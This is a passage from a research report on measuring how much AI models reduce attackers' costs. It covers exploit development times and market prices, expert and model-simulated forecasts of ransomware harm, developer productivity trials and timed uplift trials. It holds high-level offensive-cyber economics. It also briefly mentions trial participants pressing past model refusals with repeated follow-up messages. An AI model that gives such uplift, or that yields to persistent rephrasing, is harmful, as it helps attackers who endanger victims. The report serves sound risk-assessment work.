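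Hindsight probably lowers the estimates. The experts knew which route had worked, whereas the original attackers had to find it and may have abandoned several others. Some of the techniques have also become public since the attacks. WannaCry, for example, spread through an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. An expert could price that exploit at nothing, because anybody can now download it, or at what the agency spent developing it. The choice could completely change the weaponization share for that attack.

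Choosing famous attacks also affects the cost estimates, because groups that cause disasters on this scale are more likely to build their own tools than an ordinary ransomware gang, which can rent them. Even within the sample, costs were spread more evenly across the stages in the big data breaches than in the other attacks.

The high salary matters little when a stage's cost is all labour, because it cancels out of the shares and affects only the dollar figures. Dividing those by $2,000 a day gives about 103 person-days for weaponization ($206,700) and about four for installation ($8,300). Where expenses are large, however, a high salary overstates what AI can save a poorly paid attacker, as in the earlier 300-person-day example.

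The most believable result is the rough order of the stages. Weaponization was apparently a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took almost twice the share of the next stage, so only large errors could have wrongly put it first. This result is good enough for deciding which abilities to test in AI models, and DeepMind used it that way to choose its capture-the-flag challenges. It is too weak to determine whether a given model's R is 1.5 or 3.

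### Pricing each resource

DeepMind took the idea of asking for a range at each stage from *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*. That paper's model is more detailed, because each resource needed at a stage can have several alternatives, each with its own price range. In the ship example, an attacker can buy the navigation unit to practise on or use a software simulation instead. The total ranges from the lowest price of the cheapest set of alternatives to the highest price of the most expensive set.

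This structure handles substitution better than fixed stage shares do. If AI makes one alternative cheaper, the user changes its price and the tool finds the new minimum, which may involve a different route. One could run the model once with prices that assume no AI and once with prices that assume it, then divide the two minimums to get R.

Its treatment of uncertainty is less convincing. Users give each alternative a confidence between 0 and 1, where 1 means exhaustive evidence for the price. The model averages the confidence over each resource's alternatives and multiplies these averages across the resources in every stage. With twenty resources at 0.9 each, the confidence in the total is 0.12. Multiplying would make sense for estimating the probability that every price is right, but the total may be fairly accurate even when several prices are wrong, because errors in a sum partly cancel.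 Adding a badly documented alternative that no attacker would choose also lowers the confidence. The paper recommends the figure mainly for comparing attacks.

Users supply their own estimates, which the tool organises, and the prices in the ship example are the paper's own guesses. Eight security professionals tried an early version, and seven had trouble telling a resource from an alternative, though they improved quickly with practice. This mistake inflates the total, because an alternative entered as a requirement adds its full price.

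### How long exploits took to develop

Researchers have records instead of estimates for one important part of an attack, developing the exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), analysed the files of a group that developed exploits for zero-day flaws, which are flaws with no publicly available fix. The files covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For 159 of them, the files contained both the date the group found the flaw and the date it had a fully working exploit.

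The median time between the two was 22 days. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less and 71% took no more than 31 days, but 10% took over 90 days and the slowest took 955. These are calendar days, and developers sometimes put a difficult exploit aside for months, so a long interval doesn't necessarily mean a lot of work.

The files did not record how long the group had searched for each flaw. Ablon and Bogart asked six other teams, companies and individuals, whose answers ranged from two weeks to three months with an average of about a month. They then combined the search time with the median development time to estimate the labour behind one exploit:

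- salary of $150,000 plus 40% for the employer's other costs, over 261 working days: about $805 a day
- search, 30 calendar days: 21.45 working days
- development, 22 calendar days: 15.73 working days
- total: 37.18 working days, or $29,915

This estimate is probably too low. A total cost should be calculated from the mean development time, which a few very slow exploits pull well above the median. Judging by the published distribution, the mean was at least about 40 days, which would raise the estimate to roughly $40,000. Ablon and Bogart also say that they left out the cost of searches that find nothing and of flaws that nobody manages to exploit.

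Their report also includes an estimate that accounts for failures. One research team said each member delivers about four working exploits a year. At $210,000 a year per person, each exploit takes an average of 65 working days and costs $52,500. This figure relies on one team's recollection, but it is a more useful baseline than the precise-looking $29,915 because it covers all of a researcher's work that year, including dead ends.

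The records end in 2016, before AI models could have contributed to the work, so they suit a baseline without AI. Their main weakness is their age, because software makers have added protections since then. An exploit for a current phone may take far more work than one for the Windows of 2008. Specialists in one system worked faster because they already had building blocks to work from, so the median describes an established team and would underestimate the time a newcomer needs.

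The same data help account for attackers using an exploit more than once. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit and the flaw behind it stay unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, although a quarter become known in less than a year and a half. If an exploit took $52,500 of labour to develop and a group used it in ten operations over 6.9 years, the labour would cost about $5,000 per operation.

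### Prices as baselines

Attackers who can't write an exploit can sometimes buy one, so the price is a possible baseline, though it can differ widely from the cost of the labour. Ablon and Bogart found that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, with some reaching $300,000. That is roughly two to three times their estimate of the labour cost. Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, averaged only $300 to $650 on two large platforms, partly because a report doesn't have to include a reliable exploit.

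Prices reflect demand and scarcity as well as work. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price, only an expected payoff from using it. Suppose AI cuts the labour cost of an exploit from $30,000 to $3,000, but still only a handful of people can produce one. The price may stay at $100,000, in which case R is 10 for the seller and 1 for the buyer. If AI instead brings in many new sellers, competition could push the price towards $3,000 and the buyer's R towards 33.

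Many quoted prices also come from offers or listings rather than sales. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) grades the evidence. It gives a high grade to leaked documents, such as a €960,000 invoice from the spyware company Hacking Team to Sudan, and marks brokers' public price lists as offers only and advertisements on criminal forums as listings only.

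Offers for exploits vary widely. SecurityWeek reported that the broker Operation Zero was offering up to $20 million when its competitors Zerodium and Crowdfense advertised maximums of $2.5 million and $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said the other two probably paid more than they advertised and hadn't updated their price lists. Crowdfense later advertised up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit that works without any action by the phone's owner, according to the news site ForkLog. Apple's top reward for this type of exploit is $2 million, according to a discussion hosted by Schneier (2025), *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*.

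These top prices are for flaws in some of the hardest targets. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* notes that Crowdfense pays much less for flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls that connect a company's network to the internet. An attacker breaking into a company may need only one of these cheaper flaws.

Using such lists as costs can overstate what attackers or governments usually pay for an exploit. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million. The study took Zerodium's range of $10,000 to $2.5 million and set the costs of simple, medium and complex exploits a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it. A simple exploit therefore costs $632,500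 in the model, at least six times the usual government price in Ablon and Bogart's report. The method ignores how many exploits sell near the bottom of the range. Tierney and colleagues describe their costs as rough, order-of-magnitude figures.

Their study also compares the resources needed for each part of a weapon, which is more useful for the stage formula. Based on the Marine Corps programme's experience, they assumed that an implant takes at least four times the resources of an exploit, and that a payload, the part that does the intended damage or theft, takes three quarters as much as an exploit. A weapon with one of each therefore costs at least 5.75 times as much as its exploit, which makes the exploit at most 17% of the total. If AI cut the cost of exploit development to a tenth and left the other costs unchanged, R for the weapon would be at most about 1.2. VoidLink is an implant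 framework, so it belongs to the most expensive part.

The available baselines for a single exploit cover a very wide range:

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labour, without failed attempts | $29,915 |
| Labour, at four exploits per person per year | $52,500 |
| Usual price on the government market, before 2017 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| "Simple" exploit in the Marine Corps model | $632,500 |
| Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit | $7 million |
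| Operation Zero's top offer | $20 million |

If an AI agent could produce an exploit for $10,000, these figures would put R anywhere from 3 to 2,000. Some of that range reflects real differences in difficulty, since a silent break-in to a new iPhone is much harder than most of what Ablon and Bogart's developers did. The baseline therefore has to be for the same kind of target and the same reliability as the AI's exploit. The baseline also depends on the attacker, because a group with its own developers saves labour, while a group that has to buy exploits saves the price it would actually have paid. A broker's maximum offer measures neither, since it is what the broker says it would pay a researcher for the best exploit on its list.

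## Can experts forecast how much AI will help attackers?

DeepMind's survey and RAND's exploit records describe work that people had already done without AI. Forecasts of what AI will change can't draw on such records, especially if they concern models that don't exist yet. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to produce such forecasts through structured elicitation, in which specialists make estimates separately, compare their reasoning and then estimate again. SaferAI asked mainly how many attacks there would be and how often they would succeed, whereas DeepMind had asked its experts about working days and expenses.

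### How the elicitation worked

SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. Human experts assessed only one of them. In that scenario, an OC3 gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in their public-facing software. It then steals their data, encrypts their systems and demands a ransom. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

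The experts estimated ten numbers: how many gangs there would be, how many attacks each gang would attempt in a year, the chance of success at each of six steps, and two costs to the victim (the ransom and the recovery). For each number, they saw SaferAI's no-AI baseline and estimated the value with AI.

SaferAI described how capable the AI was by naming the hardest task it could solve on one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, ranked by how quickly human teams solved them, and BountyBench consists of real flaws in published software. SaferAI asked every expert to make 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks for each of the ten numbers. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts also wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the results in an online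 workshop, run by people with a record of accurate forecasting, and went through the estimates a second time.

The questions specify what the AI can do, so the experts don't have to predict when a model will be able to do it. But they still have to judge what solving a benchmark task implies about a real attack, and some objected that the task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of the project, one critic proposed describing a particular model in detail and asking experts what an attacker could do with it. SaferAI conceded in the same discussion that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation.

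It is also hard to place a real model on this scale. The best BountyBench agent that SaferAI knew of had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. But the agent had solved only two of those 14, and the other three tasks it solved were ranked much harder.

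### From separate estimates to expected harm

The estimates are inputs to the four-part product described earlier. For the ransomware scenario without AI, SaferAI uses 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, which gives about $102 million a year. Most of the damage is the victim's recovery cost, so the total is a poor guide to what a gang earns. SaferAI checked the baseline by calculating a gang's income separately. At an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack, a gang would take in about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. That seems believable, but no comparable check exists for the estimates with AI.

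The probability of success is itself a product, because SaferAI assumes that an attack fails if any of its steps fails. Three of the steps are getting into the network, running the attacker's code there, and gaining an administrator's powers. Their baseline probabilities are 60%, 50% and 70%, so an attacker gets through all three 21% of the time:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.21

Now suppose that AI adds ten percentage points to each:

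0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.336

The chance of getting through all three steps has risen by a factor of 1.6, almost as much as if AI had made the first step certain to succeed and not changed the others. If the remaining steps don't change, the success rate of the whole attack rises from 6.4% to about 10%, so a gang would need about 10 attempts per success instead of 16. If each attempt costs the same as before, the expected cost per success also falls by a factor of 1.6.

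The other factors multiply in the same way, so several modest increases can combine into a large one. If AI also increases the number of gangs by 50%, the attempts per gang by 50%, and the damage per successful attempt by 20%, annual harm grows by a factor of 4.3, to about $440 million.

Errors in the four numbers also multiply, so an expert who overestimates each one by half will overestimate the total by a factor of five. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but an expert who generally overrates AI will probably overestimate most of the numbers.

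Multiplying best guesses would also hide how unsure the experts were, so SaferAI used a random sampling technique called the Monte Carlo method. SaferAI first turned each answer into a curve of likely values. For example, if an expert was 80% confident that a gang would make between 150 and 600 attempts, the curve put 80% of its weight in that range. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each number from that expert's curves, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many thousands of times. Because each round used only one expert's curves, an expert's general view, such as expecting AI to help attackers everywhere, affected every value in that round.

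For quantities such as the number of attempts, the average of the curve is

(lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) / 6

If the lowest value is 100, the most likely 200 and the highest 900, the average is 300, which is 50% above the most likely value. The highest value strongly affects the average, although it is the one experts have the least basis for estimating. When SaferAI ran the human experts' answers through the model, the average harm with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the individual draws. A minority of very high draws pulled up this average, which is the headline figure.

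### What the experts disagreed about

The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or attempts, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so two people who both expect AI to be very useful will give similar probabilities, while their estimates of quantities have no upper limit.

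The experts also disagreed about what holds attackers back. Some thought AI could greatly increase the number of attempts, because finding flaws and writing exploits takes up most of a gang's time. Others replied that a gang might choose not to attack more often, because doing so would attract more attention from the police. Some also pointed out that the hardest part of joining the business isn't technical, which affects how many gangs there are. A gang of this type usually rents its ransomware from a larger group, and one such group, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. If these experts are right, even a very large R for technical labour would add few attackers.

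*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* deals with this problem by treating attackers' willingness as a separate part of its risk model, alongside capability and damage. SaferAI's experts had to account for willingness within their estimates of the number of gangs and attempts, which may be one reason those estimates varied so much.

SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, since disagreeing with the group is some reason to be less sure. The correlation between range width and distance from the average, calculated separately for each expert, ran from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that "90% confident" may not mean the same thing to every expert, though it doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

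Some experts also appear to have made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which they had apparently not taken into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. With only nine experts, one misread question can noticeably change an average.

### Nine scenarios, mostly without human experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of human experts. The model gave estimates in five professional roles, such as malware analyst and intelligence analyst. According to the resulting risk models, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs.

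Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But SaferAI also identifies a cause unrelated to AI's usefulness, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

This can turn an increase into a decrease. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a lowest value of 50, a most likely value of 100 and a highest value of 650. Its average is 183. A simulated expert who expects AI to help estimates the same three values as 80, 110 and 150. The most likely value rises by 10%, but the average falls to 112.

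Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest that comparisons between scenarios are more useful. The comparisons also need care, because a difference in the width of the ranges can apparently reverse the sign of a result.

The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between the simulated experts and the human ones. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

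Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the exercise with other models and found that one of the questions was ambiguous. (Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's study.) According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but in each AI panel four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. The same ambiguity might explain why one human expert's estimate was three times lower than a baseline, since $165,000 is about 3.3 times lower than $550,000, but SaferAI doesn't say which number that expert was estimating.

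Lorenz and Fritz also had AI panels predict an AI agent's already known score on a security benchmark after seeing the other agents' scores. The two strongest models they tried were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the panels' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent that was better than every agent the panel had seen. This matters because forecasts about future attackers nearly always concern AI that is better than any seen so far.

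Five simulated experts are also less varied than five people. In the first round, changing the professional background shifted an estimate by 2.4 points, while changing the underlying model shifted it by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, changing the background shifted it by only 0.5 points. SaferAI used a single model, so its five experts were probably closer to one expert answering five times. AI models were also still weaker forecasters than the best people in the tournaments that *AI forecasting in 2026* describes, where professionals ranked above every individual AI system on the current leaderboard.

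Human panels have a similar problem, though. In an earlier study by SaferAI researchers, two panels of human experts estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with AI of different abilities. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. One of the AI panels came closer to the first human panel's estimates than the second human panel did. For the most capable AI, the average estimates of the human and AI panels ranged from 38% to 82%, against a baseline of 25%. If an attempt costs the same with AI as without it, these estimates imply an R between 1.5 and 3.3 for the expected cost per success.

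### Felt and measured savings

Nobody has measured the quantities SaferAI asked about, so the best test of such judgments comes from ordinary software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised controlled trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

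The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had predicted before starting that it would shorten them by 24% and believed afterwards that it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts, who received a detailed description of the trial, made less accurate forecasts. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

These outside experts are probably the group most like SaferAI's panel, because both judged other people's work from a description. The developers' mistake is perhaps more surprising, because they had just done the tasks themselves. An attacker or security tester who reports that AI halved the time a job took could be making the same mistake.

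The measured slowdown itself shouldn't be carried over to attackers. The developers knew their code extremely well and had to meet strict standards of quality, whereas an attacker is often working in an unfamiliar network and only needs the code to run. The AI tools were also those of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the tasks were somewhat shorter with AI in both groups:

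| Estimate | Change in time with AI | R for working time |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (range +2% to +39%) | 0.84 |
| Measured later, original developers | −18% (range −38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
| Measured later, new developers | −4% (range −15% to +9%) | 1.04 |

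Both of the later ranges include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, though lower pay may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If that developer's estimate is right, R for such a job is about 10, but the data leave it out. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than the measured one. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

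The developers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help more, even though the early-2025 group had been badly wrong about how much it would help. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a writer known as TFD (2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample, but 12% on the tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. If security experts are similar, their ranking of the stages of an attack by how much AI helps deserves more trust than their estimates of R for each stage.

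By early 2026 people were reporting much larger savings. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. But the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. This gap would make sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Attackers might do the same. If an attacker uses AI to build a framework with 37 add-on modules but the attack needs only five, the time saved on the other 32 isn't a saving on the attack.

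METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The earlier trial is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people, so nobody can say how much to discount a claimed threefold gain.

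### Underestimating AI's progress

When experts forecast what AI itself will be able to do, they tend to make the opposite mistake and expect too little. In 2022, 169 people, including subject specialists and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction), made predictions in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. However, its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Models scored much higher than predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

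*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked between 2021 and 2023. Actual scores on several benchmarks were at the far upper end of what experts and superforecasters had thought possible.

More recent forecasts suggest the same tendency, though the evidence is less systematic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts still fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that AI would soon far surpass people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*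 reports that by spring 2026 the panel's members expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people and, separately, when AI would gain abilities that could raise that chance. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The participants expected these abilities no earlier than 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, AI already had some of them when the results came out.

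The wrong date doesn't show that the estimated rise from 0.3% to 1.5% was wrong, because that estimate depends on what AI can do, not when it can do it. SaferAI's questions have the same form, so the tendency to underestimate progress doesn't directly affect them. They depend instead on judging how much a given ability would help an attacker, and no published test has checked those judgments. They may be closer to what METR's outside experts got wrong, though one trial with 16 programmers is weak evidence that experts generally overestimate AI's help.

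### Why put a number on it?

Given all this, it is reasonable to say only that AI will help ransomware gangs "significantly", but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can show such a statement to be wrong. Two experts can both agree with it while one expects 10% more attacks and the other expects ten times as many. If they have to give a number for each step, they can see where they disagree.

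In the ransomware scenario, Lorenz and Fritz traced one gap to the wording of a single question because they had separate estimates with written reasons. The human experts' disagreement about gangs and attempts was also partly about business arrangements and fear of the police. Interviews with former gang members or court records might resolve that part of the disagreement, but a better cybersecurity benchmark wouldn't.

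Murray, Barrett and colleagues also argue that numerical forecasts can be checked against events and corrected. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses hardly change, researchers know they have to explain the difference. This check is feasible in principle for ransomware, because a tenfold rise across the industry would be hard to miss. SaferAI compared its baseline with an outside estimate that victims paid $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024.

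Interpreting a smaller change would be much harder. Police action against LockBit in 2024 disrupted one of the largest ransomware groups, and payments vary a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. SaferAI's estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences don't improve. If the predicted harm failed to appear, people defending the estimates could blame either assumption instead of the experts' judgment.

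*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on questions that will have answers within six to 24 months, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. To help estimate attackers' costs, the questions would have to cover how people perform with AI as well as how AI scores on tests. For example, just before a trial, experts could predict how much faster security testers will complete a fixed exercise with a new model.

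## What do timed trials with people show?

A randomised controlled trial can measure costs both with and without AI, because one group works without it. Incident reports lack this baseline, and experts have to estimate it.

RAND ran a timed trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people attempted three attack chains on practice systems. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Some participants were novices and others had technical skills, including some background in security, but none were meant to represent expert attackers.

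Half of the participants could use AI models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used these models as chatbots, so the AI gave advice and the participants had to carry it out.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so gaps this large could easily arise by chance even if AI made no difference.

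Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without helping equally at every later step. The basic skills would help both volunteers and real attackers, but the motivation may matter less outside a trial. A volunteer who can't see how to begin may lose interest, whereas someone hoping for a ransom already has a reason to persist.

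Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and an attacker using a model without safeguards might gain more.

### Comparing only the people who finish

The figures of 2.2 and 1.4 cover only people who finished, but AI can change who finishes as well as how fast they work. Suppose 50 people attempt a task without AI and 50 attempt it with AI, and everyone has eight hours. Without AI, ten people finish, taking an average of three hours. With AI, ten equally able people finish, averaging 1.5 hours, and ten more who would have failed without AI also finish, averaging six hours.

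AI has halved the time of the stronger people and doubled the number of successes. Yet the average finisher now takes 3.75 hours instead of three, so comparing finishers makes AI look like a hindrance. The same results support four different values of R:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time of those who finish | 3 hours | 3.75 hours | 0.8 |
| Average time of those who would finish either way | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.0 |
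| Average time of everyone, counting non-finishers as eight hours | 7.0 hours | 6.3 hours | 1.1 |
| Total hours worked per success | 35 hours | 15.75 hours | 2.2 |

Nobody could calculate the second row in a real trial, because researchers see each person only with AI or only without it. They can't tell which AI users would have finished without AI.

The capped average in the third row includes everyone, so it compares the full randomly assigned groups. But it can hide large savings beyond the eight-hour limit. Someone who would have needed 20 hours without AI and nine with it counts as eight hours either way. The last row shows the expected labour per success, which suits a gang that can keep making new attempts of up to eight hours until one works.

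Comparing only the people who finish can also overstate how much AI speeds people up. If the ten stronger people had still taken three hours with AI, but the ten new finishers had needed only one hour, the finishers' average would have dropped from three hours to two. R would then be 1.5, even though nobody who could already do the task had become faster.

This problem probably affects RAND's figure for novices more than its figure for technical participants, because AI changed the novices' completion rate more. If 30% of novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% finished it with AI, more than a third of the novices who finished with AI would have failed without it. Part of the gap between 2.2 and 1.4 may therefore come from differences in who finished.

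Something similar happened in METR's second trial of programmers. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. If the abandoned tasks would have taken longest by hand, the remaining data make working without AI look faster than it was.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, kept non-finishers in their analysis. In their eight-week trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. For each task, the researchers plotted the share of each group that had succeeded by each day (a Kaplan-Meier curve). From these curves they calculated the average time to success, capped at the length of the trial, as in the example. On this measure, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier at the cell-growing task, and the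 groups did not differ significantly on the others.

### How many people a trial needs

The chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size is called its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. When the outcome is success or failure, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 and p2 are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. To detect a rise from 30% to 48%, a trial needs

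n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.18² ≈ 110

so about 220 people in total. RAND had 157, divided between two skill tiers. If the tiers were equal in size and 30% of novices finished without AI, about 39 novices in each group attempted the easiest chain. The power to detect an 18-point gain was then a little under 40%, so the trial would probably have missed a real effect of that size.

The 95% range around the 18-point gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. That includes no effect, but also AI more than doubling the novices' completion rate, so the result offers little reassurance. With groups this small, only a gain of about 21 points or more would be statistically significant, so if the true gain were 18 points, any trial of this size that reported a significant gain would have overstated it.

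The trial is even weaker evidence that novices gain more than technical participants. Testing that claim requires comparing two differences, each with its own error. If technical participants' completion rate rose from 50% to 55%, detecting the 13-point gap between their gain and the novices' gain would take about 440 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,800 in all.

Few trials of AI assistance are that large. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about trials they had run or were running, and the median trial had 110 participants in total. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one laboratory trial with eight people and another with ten. Standards may also become stricter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends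 a false-alarm risk of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number in the example to about 190 per group.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) instead suggests that the number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, enough for a fair chance of seeing a success that happens once in a hundred attempts.

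This approach makes sense for persistent attackers, who care whether they ever succeed, not how the average beginner does. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one such success, and a 95% chance takes about 300 people. A single success also wouldn't show that AI was responsible unless there was a similar group working without AI for comparison.

### Meta's trial in 2024

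Two years before RAND's results appeared, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people carry out attacks. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model.

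With AI, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences were statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole challenge.

Testing the same person twice reduces noise from differences in skill, but everyone in this trial used AI second, so they may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised. Wan and colleagues also mention effects that could have hurt performance with AI. Some participants had less time because the AI hour ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the full output. Randomising who started with AI would have separated most of these effects from the effect of the AI.

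Comparing the share of attempted phases that each group completes has a problem similar to comparing finishers. If AI helps someone through the early phases, that person then attempts a harder one, and failing it lowers the AI group's share.

Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit for non-experts was marginal and inconsistent. They acknowledged that the trial could detect only large effects, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Its result also can't be used as an estimate for current models, because the trial tested a 2024 chatbot.

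### Lessons from two biology trials

Hong and colleagues planned for a much larger effect than they found. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete three core tasks, so about 75 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, five people (6.6%) completed the tasks without AI and four (5.2%) completed them with it.

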